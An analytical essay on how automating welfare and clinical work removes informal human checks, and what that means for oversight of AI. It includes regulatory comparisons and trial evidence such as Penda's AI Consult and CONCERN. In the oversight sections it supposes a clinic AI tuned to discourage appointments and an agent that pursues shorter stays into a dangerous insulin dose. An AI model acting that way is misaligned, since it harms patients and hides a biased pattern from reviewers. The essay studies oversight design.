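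Automation can work well when a decision depends on a few reliable facts. Eubanks's example is the Social Security Administration, which successfully automated its payments. It calculates them from credits that people have earned, so it doesn't have to check anyone's current income or readiness to work. A welfare office needs to know much more about an applicant's life, and some of that information changes every month.

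Caseworkers also had faults. Eubanks notes that recipients accused them of racial and class bias and of treating clients like criminals. The governor, Mitch Daniels, said the old system was full of errors and fraud, and repeatedly cited a case in which two caseworkers had helped recipients steal about $8,000. A caseworker who knows a family well enough to correct an honest mistake on their form can also help them hide a dishonest answer.

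### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed a narrower kind of contact, so it is easier to see what that contact had done. The welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported every fortnight with the annual income on their tax records. A difference might mean that the agency had overpaid someone, or it might have an innocent explanation. Staff used to investigate about 20,000 of these cases a year and could ask employers for payslips.

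From 2015, the government automated most of this work and sent people letters asking them to explain the difference themselves. If they didn't reply or no longer had their payslips, the software divided their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and worked out a debt from the average.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next six. She correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. The software would average her A$13,000 over the whole year and record A$500 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. A member of staff could have found the mistake by asking when she had worked.

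The scheme could send up to 20,000 letters in a week. Around the end of 2016, recipients began comparing their experiences in public, and journalists took up the story. Some staff had also noticed the errors. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, later told a royal commission that she had warned senior officials about them, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted on her warning.

In 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had calculated by averaging. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

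Averaging was a bad rule and would have produced false debts even if staff had applied it to everyone. The government also wanted to save money. But the agency needed a shortcut like averaging once it had nobody to collect the payslips. Staff had also limited the damage by working slowly. A misguided officer might have sent out a few dozen wrong debts before someone complained, while the software could send thousands.

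### AI that phones patients

AI is taking over some of nurses' calls to patients. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya phones patients to give them instructions and answer their questions before they have a stent fitted to open an artery. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that Sofiya saved more than 200 hours of nursing time in five months, or about nine hours a week.

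A nurse who makes this call can notice things she wasn't calling about. She may hear that the patient is too breathless to finish a sentence, or learn that his wife, who sorts his tablets, has just gone into hospital. An AI agent could pick up some of this if its designers planned for it, and it never has to rush to the next patient. But the nurse may be on the ward the next morning and recognise him.

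The 200 hours measure time saved, not whether Sofiya misses more or less than a nurse. Denash Forbes, who has been a nurse at Mount Sinai for 37 years, told the New York City Council that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work. Maher reports that Robbie Freeman, who leads digital technology at the hospital, said he wants AI to support clinical decisions, not replace them. If nurses check every call, that takes up some of the time saved, but a person can still catch what Sofiya misses.

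Staff at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences have to make hundreds of calls a week to prepare patients for surgery, but many patients answer the phone only in the evening. On these calls, nurses ask about prescriptions, heart conditions and sleep apnoea, which can make an anaesthetic dangerous. Since January 2025, the hospital has used an AI assistant from the company Qventus to contact patients, obtain their medical records and summarise the records for staff, according to Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back*.

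This may be safer than relying on nurses alone, because a nurse who can't reach a patient won't learn about his sleep apnoea. Qventus promotes its product as a way to speed up surgery, reduce cancellations and ease burnout. None of these outcomes measures errors directly, though a hospital may cancel fewer operations partly because it finds problems earlier.

Roschelle Fritz, a nursing researcher at the University of California, Davis, told Euronews that chatbots may suit people who are fairly healthy and take an active part in their care. The very sick need most of the care, and it isn't clear that chatbots work for them. The price will tempt hospitals anyway. Hippocratic AI, another company in this business, at first advertised its assistants at $9 an hour, compared with about $40 for a registered nurse.

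Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, describe a fictional hospital discharge that goes wrong. An AI nurse on a screen is explaining to an older man how to go home, but it can't understand his accent. He doesn't know how to follow up with his specialists, and he throws a shoe at the screen. Wells and Park based the scene on real nurses' experiences, but because it is fictional, it can't show how often such things happen. A human nurse might also have struggled with his accent, but she would have seen that he was confused and could have fetched his daughter or an interpreter.

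### Utah's prescription renewals

In early 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term drugs without a doctor's approval. According to Scientific American, supporters say it frees up doctors' time, while physicians' associations oppose removing human oversight.

Automating prescription renewals may remove much less human contact than was lost in Indiana. Many doctors already renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of tablets. But a renewal is sometimes the only time all year that a doctor opens the patient's file. The doctor may notice that she is overdue for a kidney test, or remember that she was hoping to become pregnant, which would make some blood pressure drugs dangerous. An AI system can ask about side effects and pregnancy every time, which a doctor working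 through fifty requests probably won't do.

Doctronic's plan was for doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI worked alone. The company has reported that its AI's treatment plans agreed with clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That is a strong result, but urgent care patients come because something feels wrong and they want to talk about it, whereas a patient renewing a prescription may think everything is fine. The pilot would provide better evidence if Utah compared how often the AI and ordinary practices renewed drugs that patients should have stopped taking.

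### The nurses at Montefiore

When twelve nurses at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, returned to work in February 2026 after a 41-day strike, they had to use a new tool. They worked in utilisation review, checking that patients' care is medically necessary and that insurance will pay for it. The tool, from Datavant, shortened the process of sending patient information to insurers. Prism (2026) reports that the nurses expected to use it only until they had cleared the backlog from the strike. Montefiore laid off all 12 in July.

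Their union says that AI replaced them. Montefiore calls that "inaccurate and misleading" and says the tool is a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. It is also unclear how much of the work AI now does. Datavant calls its product an AI platform on its website, but one nurse told the Bronx Times that management had said it wasn't AI. As she understood it, either a nurse or a machine would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart to send them to the insurer, but she didn't know which.

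The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help* reports that the nurses also argued with insurers about coverage. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, said most of the cases were complex and didn't "fit a template". A nurse who has to justify another week in hospital reads the chart more closely than most people. If one note records that a patient can walk and another that he can't stand, she has to find out which is right before the insurer asks. So an administrative job can include a clinical check that isn't in the job description.

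No published figures seem to compare errors or refused claims before and after the change. One nurse's prediction that the machine would get complicated cases wrong is plausible, but she made it while her colleagues were losing their jobs. The hospital also has an interest in its own account.

The nurses' new contract requires Montefiore to meet the union if AI reduces staffing or interferes with patient care. The union says no meeting took place and has filed a grievance. *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Montefiore's executives say the clause may not apply because they don't know exactly which technology their contractor, Datavant, uses. But if a hospital doesn't know how a contractor does the work, it can't easily tell which of the nurses' checks have disappeared.

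A hospital in Springfield, Ohio, is replacing dozens of technicians who watch patients' heart rhythms on monitors and alert nurses to emergencies. The hospital says the new technology will bring critical information closer to the bedside (Wilkins, 2026, *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*). Sending information straight to the nurse could save vital seconds. But a technician can phone the nurse to ask whether the patient is just brushing his teeth, which can look like a dangerous rhythm on the monitor. Without the technician, the nurse may have to respond to every false alarm herself.

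### What colleagues learn when someone asks them

AI can also replace conversations between professionals, even if everyone keeps their job. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, describes this in the KFF podcast episode *AI* (2026). When he had a question that didn't justify a formal consultation, he used to hope to run into an infectious disease specialist in the hallway. Now he asks an AI tool, for instance, what could be causing fever and shortness of breath in an 82-year-old with leukaemia.

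The AI is always available, while meeting the right specialist in the hallway depended on luck. It also has information on rare diseases that the specialist may have forgotten. Wachter argues that AI should be judged against the care patients actually get, which is often poor or hard to obtain.

But the specialist also learned something from the question. If three doctors ask her about unexplained pneumonia in the same week, she may suspect that something is growing in the hospital's water pipes. If they each ask an AI, they may all get good answers and still not know about each other's patients. A hospital could program its AI to look for such patterns, but that wouldn't cover a doctor who uses a separate app on his phone.

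The specialist may also know the patient. When Wachter mentions the 82-year-old, she might say she treated him last year and that he keeps parrots, which can carry a form of pneumonia. Wachter wouldn't have mentioned the parrots to the AI, because he didn't know about them.

Other people can overhear a conversation too. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, was treating a woman with low blood pressure when the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis. The protocol called for a lot of intravenous fluid. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys might not cope, but the nurse in charge told him to go ahead. He refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument changed the treatment. Scientific American reports that the doctor ordered a drug instead of fluids, while Euronews reports that the patient got fluids slowly. If Hart had typed his concern into a phone, a good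 AI would probably have agreed with him, but the doctor wouldn't have known anything was wrong.

The share of questions that people take to AI doesn't show how much less they talk to each other. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53. Some said Claude had become the first place they went with questions they used to ask colleagues. One estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions went to Claude, but said they also asked far more questions than before. If that person asked five times as many and took 80% to Claude, colleagues would still get the same number.

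A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. But the senior engineer may have learned less. Suppose a new employee asks how to use a piece of code, and the colleague who wrote it replies that it will be deleted on Friday. Claude could explain the code perfectly, but its answer would leave out the deletion unless someone had written the plan down. The colleague would also learn from the question that someone was about to depend on the code.

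Questions also show experienced staff what a beginner doesn't understand. In *Empowering Social Service with AI* (Tan, Soh and colleagues, 2025), 24 social workers and supervisors in Southeast Asia tried an AI tool on real case notes with the names removed. Newer workers got ideas from it for helping clients, and supervisors thought it could be useful to them. But in earlier workshops, some senior staff had worried that inexperienced workers would adopt poor suggestions without noticing. A junior who asks a supervisor how to help a violent teenager reveals that she has never handled such a case, and the supervisor may decide to come along. If she asks the AI first and presents a polished plan, the supervisor may assume that she knows what she is doing.

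### Asking a chatbot in private

Patients can also get advice without their clinician knowing. Many adults who told KFF they had asked a chatbot about their health never followed up with a professional. Those who did follow up may not have mentioned the chatbot.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her dizziness but forgets to say that she recently started taking a new blood pressure drug. The chatbot suggests an inner ear problem, and she asks her doctor for something to treat it. If she mentions the chatbot, the doctor can ask what she told it and notice what she left out. Otherwise, the doctor hears a confident patient with a likely explanation and may look no further. Patients have long brought their doctors explanations from search engines and relatives, but a chatbot can answer every follow-up question until its conclusion feels settled. It can also help by asking about new medication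 before the doctor does.

*I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (Liu and Ishfaq, 2026) asked 17 young American adults with mild or moderate signs of distress how chatbots should help people cope with their emotions. Participants imagined using a chatbot to work out what they wanted to say to someone and to rehearse difficult conversations. One had told a chatbot how another person usually reacted and asked how to word things without upsetting them. A chatbot could help this way before a first therapy appointment, when people often don't know where to begin.

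The participants also identified risks, such as chatbots discouraging people from giving and receiving support. If someone tells a friend that she can't sleep, the friend may notice a month later that she looks worse, and may feel able to talk about his own troubles. The study is small and mostly about what people imagined, so it can't show whether chatbots lead people towards or away from each other.

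A doctor can learn some of what passed privately between a patient and a chatbot by asking, "Have you looked this up anywhere?" If the patient hands over her phone, the doctor can read the whole exchange, which is more than doctors ever learned about a patient's conversation with a neighbour. The doctor can't do either if the chatbot's answer persuades her not to make an appointment.

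## What does this mean for human oversight of AI?

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements that let people notice, question, correct or stop what a system does. Lawmakers usually picture one designated reviewer who approves each output before it takes effect, as a doctor does with a scribe's note. Hospitals have long also relied on looser oversight, in which many people each know part of the situation and can object. A nurse may know that a patient can't swallow, and his daughter may know that he stopped taking one of his tablets in May. Either could stop a mistake in the treatment plan, even though neither could approve the whole plan.

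A single reviewer is easier to organise because a hospital can name her, train her and hold her responsible. When many people could object, each may assume that somebody else will, which may be partly why nurses on two shifts didn't ask about the missing antibiotics. But a single reviewer has only her own knowledge and attention, and she may have a hundred outputs to approve in a day.

### What the rules require

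| Rule | What it covers | The reviewer's part | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | Watch the system, and override or stop it if necessary | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| California's AB 3030 | AI-generated messages to patients about clinical matters | Optional, but a licensed provider's review removes the duty to disclose the AI | In force since January 2025 |
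| California's SB 1120 | Health insurers' use of AI to judge whether care is necessary | A licensed professional must make any decision to deny, delay or change care | In force since January 2025 |

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, reverse their outputs and stay aware of automation bias. Its *Article 26* requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires an overseer to have met the person a decision affects, or gives that person a way to reach the overseer. Article 26 does require organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them, which may lead those people to check the results more carefully.

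The EU had planned to apply these rules to many high-risk systems from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. These systems include software that decides who gets public benefits or which emergency patients doctors see first. AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028, and Mondaq places AI-enabled medical devices in this second group. A scribe that only writes notes may belong to neither group. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

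AB 3030 involves the patient in oversight instead. If a clinic uses generative AI to write to her about her health, the message must disclose this and explain how to reach a human. The clinic can leave out both if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. This exemption is reasonable because the provider has taken responsibility and patients would soon ignore a warning that appeared on every message. But it assumes that reviewers catch errors, and physicians in Biro's test often sent faulty drafts unedited. A patient who received one of those drafts would see no notice prompting her to doubt it.

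SB 1120 comes closer to requiring knowledge of the person. The software may not rely only on group data, and the professional who decides must consider the patient's clinical history and circumstances, as well as her doctor's recommendation. But the professional can learn all this from a file without speaking to the patient or her doctor.

Article 14 requires more than one reviewer only when a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two qualified people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. The second person adds less protection if both are likely to make the same mistakes.

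### Why a second check may add nothing

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, the first misses 100. If their misses are independent, the second catches 90 of those, so together they miss 10, or 1%.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 errors are false matches between people who look almost identical, and that both reviewers miss all 100 but catch the other 900. Each reviewer still misses 10% of the errors, so testing either one alone would give the same result as before. But together they also miss 10%, because the second reviewer catches no errors that the first missed.

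Most real pairs of checks probably fall somewhere in between. If each check misses a share *m* of errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

With *m* at 10%, the result is 1% at a correlation of 0, 5.5% at 0.5, and 10% at 1. The 5.5% is more than five times what someone who assumed independence would expect.

Two checks also miss the same errors when the second relies only on what the first passed on, as when a nurse checks a prescription against the same AI summary that left out the patient's allergy.

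Suppose an AI system reads patients' records, summarises them and recommends treatment, and 1,000 of its recommendations are wrong. In 600 of these, the recommendation conflicts with something in the summary. In the other 400, the AI overlooked a fact in the records, so the summary omits it. A reviewer who reads only the summaries and catches 90% of the conflicts will stop 540 of the wrong recommendations and miss the other 460.

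The hospital could add a second reviewer who reads the same summaries just as carefully. Even if her misses were independent of the first reviewer's, she would catch only 54 more errors, leaving 406. If someone phoned each patient instead, and half of the overlooked facts came up in conversation, 260 errors would remain.

These numbers are invented, and phoning every patient would take much longer than reading a summary. A reviewer can also get independent information from the original record, if she has time to open it and somebody recorded the missing fact. But a hospital that adds a reviewer without giving her a source of information besides the summary may get much less protection than it expects.

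### Why misalignment is hard to see one case at a time

Misalignment can be hard to see in any single output, as with the invented AI notes that drifted towards higher billing. Suppose a clinic's AI drafts replies to patients, and its developer has tuned it to reduce appointments. When a patient named Mr Osei writes about a cough, the AI suggests waiting another week. This is often good advice, and a clinician who sees one message at a time would approve it. But the receptionist knows that Mr Osei rarely contacts the clinic and that this is his fourth message since Easter.

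A single message also provides very little evidence. Suppose good clinicians would advise waiting in 30% of these cases, and the AI does so in 50%. The AI is only about 1.7 times as likely as a good clinician to advise waiting, so one such reply should hardly change a reviewer's mind. In 100 similar cases, good clinicians would usually advise waiting between 21 and 39 times, while the AI would do so about 50 times. Anyone who compared all 100 replies and knew how often good clinicians advise waiting would see the problem.

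People can make such comparisons by talking, as Robodebt's recipients did when they described their debt letters in public.

Sometimes only a person who knows the patient can tell that something is wrong. Sim and Choo describe research in which people tried prototypes of AI agents meant to represent their wishes about medical care if they became too ill to speak. Participants asked whether an agent would make *their* decision or the *right* decision, and were wary of agents that seemed to reinterpret what they had said. If an agent made a woman's wishes a little more conventional each time it restated them, a doctor who had never met her would probably find the result sensible, but her sister might object that the woman would never have agreed to a feeding tube.

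The sister might also defer to the AI. Sim and Choo found that people could come to see an AI as an authority even when nobody had given it the power to decide, and they warn that fluent, emotionally warm language may encourage this.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people who know a patient detect a misaligned system sooner than reviewers who don't. Talking also wouldn't always help. If the AI tells every patient to wait another week, two patients who compare messages will find the same advice, which may reassure them both. They need someone who remembers what the clinic used to advise, or who knows that one of them should have seen a doctor.

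### What numbers reveal and people miss

Relationships can also hide a pattern of harm. A public inquiry found that Harold Shipman, a family doctor in the north of England, had murdered about 215 patients, most of them older women. Many of his patients liked and trusted him, and each death looked natural enough on its certificate. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues later showed that routine monitoring of death rates among Shipman's patients could have raised the alarm years before his arrest in 1998.

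A local undertaker and a doctor at a neighbouring practice became worried about the number of deaths among Shipman's patients, and the doctor told the coroner. The police investigated but found too little to act on, and Shipman killed again. He was finally caught because he forged a victim's will and her daughter didn't believe her mother had written it. Death rates could have shown that something was wrong at the practice, but not that the will was forged.

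Aggregate data should be even more useful for overseeing AI, because software can keep a copy of everything it writes. An analyst with a year of the clinic's replies could discover in an afternoon that too many of them advised patients to wait. The receptionist would probably never hear about the patients who gave up after one message. But the analyst has to think of counting that advice and needs access to the replies, which the company that tuned the system may control. The analyst could learn what to look for from the receptionist's remark about Mr Osei.

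### When someone inside the organisation objects

A person who finds a problem still has to get somebody to act on it. Traci Tamiko Eto says she tried to do this at the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital system, which she sued in federal court in Minnesota on 6 July 2026. Romero (2026), in *AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints*, reports that Eto joined Mayo in December 2023 as director of research operations, managing 36 employees. Her job included bringing Mayo's research into line with federal standards for AI.

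Eto alleges that senior colleagues pushed to skip or rush the ethics review that federal rules require for studies involving people. She says that when she wanted a review board to look again at how Mayo removed identifying details from patient data, her supervisor told her this would slow research and make Mayo lose its competitive advantage. MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* (2026) also reports her allegation that the team behind a digital assistant called MAYA deleted unfavourable results. She alleges that ten separate whistleblower reports raised similar concerns, including that researchers were trying to disguise a 67% error rate.

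She took her concerns to Mayo's legal department in February 2025. According to the complaint, managers then left her out of leadership meetings, demoted her and eliminated her job while she was on medical leave. Her employment ended that December. She also alleges that Mayo marks staff who raise compliance concerns as ineligible for rehire in outside systems those staff can't see.

Mayo told MPR News that it doesn't comment on litigation, but that its research follows the law and it is committed to developing AI responsibly. Paubox, which sells secure email to health care organisations, reports that Mayo has asked the court to dismiss the case. Eto's allegations remain unproven, and some of the evidence could support either side. In March 2025 she received a $7,000 raise and a note thanking her for being a valuable partner. This suggests that her work was good, but also that her managers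 hadn't turned against her as soon as she went to the lawyers.

Mayo Clinic Platform's *Digital Health Frontier Column*, which isn't a reply to the lawsuit, describes Mayo's formal review of every clinical AI application before staff use it, with more than 100 reviewed in one year. If Eto's account is true, people noticed the problems with MAYA but couldn't get those in charge to act. Ten reports wouldn't necessarily be independent observations, since several colleagues could have heard about the same deleted results from one person. The 67% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an error.

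The European rules will require overseers to have authority, and Eto formally had plenty. But if her supervisor could take that authority away after she used it, her title did little to protect patients.

### What it is like to be the reviewer

Oversight can also fail because the work is tedious and lonely. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four small groups of people from computer science and psychology to check how an AI had graded students' tests (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*). Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

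Many participants checked every test in turn and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they knew about the AI's weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points, or to check that borderline cases were fair. They also wanted to understand their role and how the AI reached its decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with other overseers.

Contact with other overseers could help people catch errors, as well as make the job more pleasant. A reviewer who sees one strange grade may assume it is a one-off until a colleague mentions seeing the same thing. But the workshops recorded what people wanted from the job, not whether talking to each other helped in this way. Participants also spent only 20 minutes on a task that real overseers might do for years. Faas and colleagues warn that long periods of monitoring can become monotonous and stressful,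 and can take experts away from the work they trained for.

Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. A rested, conscientious doctor who can reject any recommendation may still lack the knowledge if she sees only an AI summary. The graders were better placed because they could see the students' actual answers.

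### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a much broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* about what happens when AI replaces people. They think people keep institutions roughly in line with human interests in two ways. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions can't run without human workers. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom may leave, strike or refuse an order.

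If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, competition will push institutions to use it, and they will have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit's team compares this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. People who no longer earn much would also have less influence as consumers, and institutions with more money and better AI could shape culture and politics in their favour. Eventually, people might be unable to regain control. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

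A long strike is expensive for a hospital that can't easily replace its nurses, and this probably helped the nurses at Montefiore, for example, win a contract clause about AI. If software had already been doing the work of the 12 nurses in utilisation review, their absence would have cost the hospital less.

History gives some reason to doubt that being needed protects people. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers yet treated them brutally. Workers gain influence from being needed only if they can leave or refuse to work. Institutions also look after many people whose labour they don't need. For example, governments pay pensions to people who will never work again, partly because voters expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit's team could reply that ordinary people won and kept the vote partly because states needed them as workers and soldiers.

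An AI system designed to reject unlawful instructions might also refuse where a junior official, afraid of losing their income, would comply. But whoever controls the system may be able to change what it rejects overnight in every office at once, whereas it is much harder to change what 1,500 caseworkers are willing to do.

The health evidence supports only a small part of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It shows that people do useful checking outside their job descriptions, and that they may have less contact when software carries their messages. It doesn't show that a hospital with fewer nurses pursues different goals. A nurse who asks "with her kidneys?" isn't using her bargaining power, and the doctor will usually be glad she asked.

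Such losses are not always permanent, as Indiana's return to local offices showed. But Indiana changed course within three years, while many people still remembered how the old offices worked. A welfare agency that had used AI for twenty years might have nobody left who had ever interviewed an applicant.

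## Can the lost checks be replaced?

An organisation that loses informal checks can use AI to look for errors, or it can deliberately keep some of the human contact that used to reveal them. There is much more evidence about using AI this way, but it comes from places where clinicians still met their patients.

### AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship, and who often has no senior colleague to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review each section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, when the officer finishes it. The officer then sees a green tick, a yellow bell that they can ignore, or a red pop-up. They must acknowledge the red pop-up before continuing, but they still make every decision.

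*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians to receive AI Consult. For the other half, the software ran but showed them nothing. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

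Some of this improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care, because clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. If a clinician told a mother which warning signs to watch for but didn't write them down, a rater might have counted an error that never happened. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it. Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients responded to the follow-up call.

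AI Consult made little difference until Penda worked to get clinicians to use it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance, and both groups left serious warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, discussed real cases at training sessions and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Talking to colleagues probably helped clinicians use the AI, but Penda changed too much at once to show by how much.

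Timing mattered too. Penda had first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda, which tested whether AI Consult affected patients' health. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

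Expert reviewers again preferred the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans. They also rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. This time, they had no extra incentives to use the tool. A newer model than GPT-4o might give better advice, but clinicians would still have to act on it.

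AI Consult can draw on a great deal of medical knowledge, but its only information about the patient is what the clinician has typed. In three of the 12 safety reports from the first study, it couldn't have helped, because nobody had entered the important details or the patient had left before care was complete. Michigan Public (2026) describes a case where it did help. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed it on any other day and credits AI Consult, but she still had to listen to the baby's heart.

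Both studies added AI to visits that kept all their usual human checks, so they can't show what would happen if AI replaced some of those checks.

### A warning system that depends on worried nurses

The CONCERN early warning system predicts which hospital patients are about to get worse. Most of these systems use measurements like blood pressure, and NEJM Journal Watch notes that their results have been mixed. CONCERN instead uses patterns in how nurses document their work. A nurse who is worried about a patient may check his blood pressure more often, even waking him at 3 a.m., or add a comment that no rule requires. The software turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red score, updates it every hour and shows it to the patient's nurses and doctors.

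Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals to show the score or to continue as usual (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2025). Across 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death was 35.6% lower in units that showed the score. The death rate was 0.55% in those units and 0.95% in the others, or about one fewer death for every 250 patients.

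Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, probably because doctors acted sooner. This complicates the mortality result because the researchers counted a death only if it was the first serious event in a patient's stay, which left out people who died after such a transfer. But there were only about two additional transfers per 1,000 patients and four fewer deaths, so even if every additional transferred patient had died, that would explain less than half of the difference. The trial took place during the pandemic in two urban health systems, and hospitals with other charting habits might get different results.

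CONCERN partly restores an informal channel that electronic records had weakened. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, nurses with paper charts could circle a worrying value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front, but their comments in the electronic record rarely get read. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* notes that nurses can also find it hard to justify a worry before the vital signs change. With CONCERN, a nurse's extra checks can alert a doctor even if the nurse can't yet explain what is wrong.

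Other people's worries can reach the software in the same way. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher, gives the example of a relative who rushes out to fetch the nurse. The nurse takes another set of measurements, and the software picks up the additional entries without identifying who prompted them.

Automated charting could erase these traces of human attention. If monitors record every patient's blood pressure every 15 minutes, the record may no longer show that a nurse went back four times to check on one pale man. If software fills in the optional fields for everyone, a completed field no longer suggests that anyone was worried. Rossetti, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data*, warn that monitor feeds and ambient listening can change what the data mean in ways that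 later analysts may not see. They don't predict that CONCERN would stop working, and nobody seems to have tested whether it would.

Some kinds of automation could preserve the traces or even improve them. HIT Consultant (2026) describes a product that turns a nurse's spoken assessment into chart entries, which she must confirm. She would still decide when to assess the patient. The software could also record the time accurately, whereas now, as Gleason points out, a busy nurse may enter measurements long after taking them. Automation could also give nurses more time at the bedside. A hospital that introduces it should check whether CONCERN's predictions get worse, and retrain the model if they do.

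Sometimes the important clue is something a nurse didn't do. Rossetti (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI*. A nurse delays a patient's insulin because his meal hasn't arrived, and gives him crackers. An AI agent whose task is to shorten hospital stays detects only that the insulin is late, and recommends that a resident give it. The resident does, and the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low. If the resident had asked the nurse why she was waiting, she could have explained that the patient hadn't eaten.

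### Keeping people in contact

An organisation could also protect some human contact when it introduces AI. It could have patients check their notes, organise talk among colleagues, make random calls, name a contact for AI-handled cases or have AI drafts read back. Nobody seems to have tested any of these five measures as a way to catch errors around an AI intermediary. There is evidence from before AI scribes that patients find mistakes in their notes and that organised talk among colleagues can help. The other three are untested proposals.

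**Patients read and correct their notes.** Many patients in Bell's survey had found mistakes, but staff in Uppsala had no duty to read patients' comments. A better system would send corrections to someone who has to answer them. This takes staff time, and it least helps patients who don't read or can't understand their notes.

**Staff call a random sample of patients.** If an AI agent handles routine cases, a nurse could phone some of the patients and ask them to describe what happened in their own words. A random sample would include patients who don't know anything is wrong. Suppose the AI handles 2,000 cases a month, the nurse tries to call 100 patients, and 39 respond, as at Penda. If 1% of cases contain an error that a call would reveal, the nurse has a 32% chance of finding at least one in a month and a 99% chance in a year. The calls would reveal a persistent problem, but too late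 for many of the people affected. At ten minutes each, the 39 conversations would take six and a half hours a month, plus the time spent on unanswered calls.

The nurse should ask which drugs patients are taking and why, because satisfaction can be misleading. At Penda, 7.9% of patients whose medication the raters considered inappropriate sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Some patients may have been happy to get an antibiotic they didn't need.

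**Patients can reach a named person.** A patient who notices a mistake needs someone who can correct it, and Indiana's rejection letters did not give a name. Martha's Rule gives families a team to call instead of one person, and thousands have used it. A named contact might also remember a patient's previous call. But the contact needs time to answer and someone to cover holidays, or patients will just reach voicemail.

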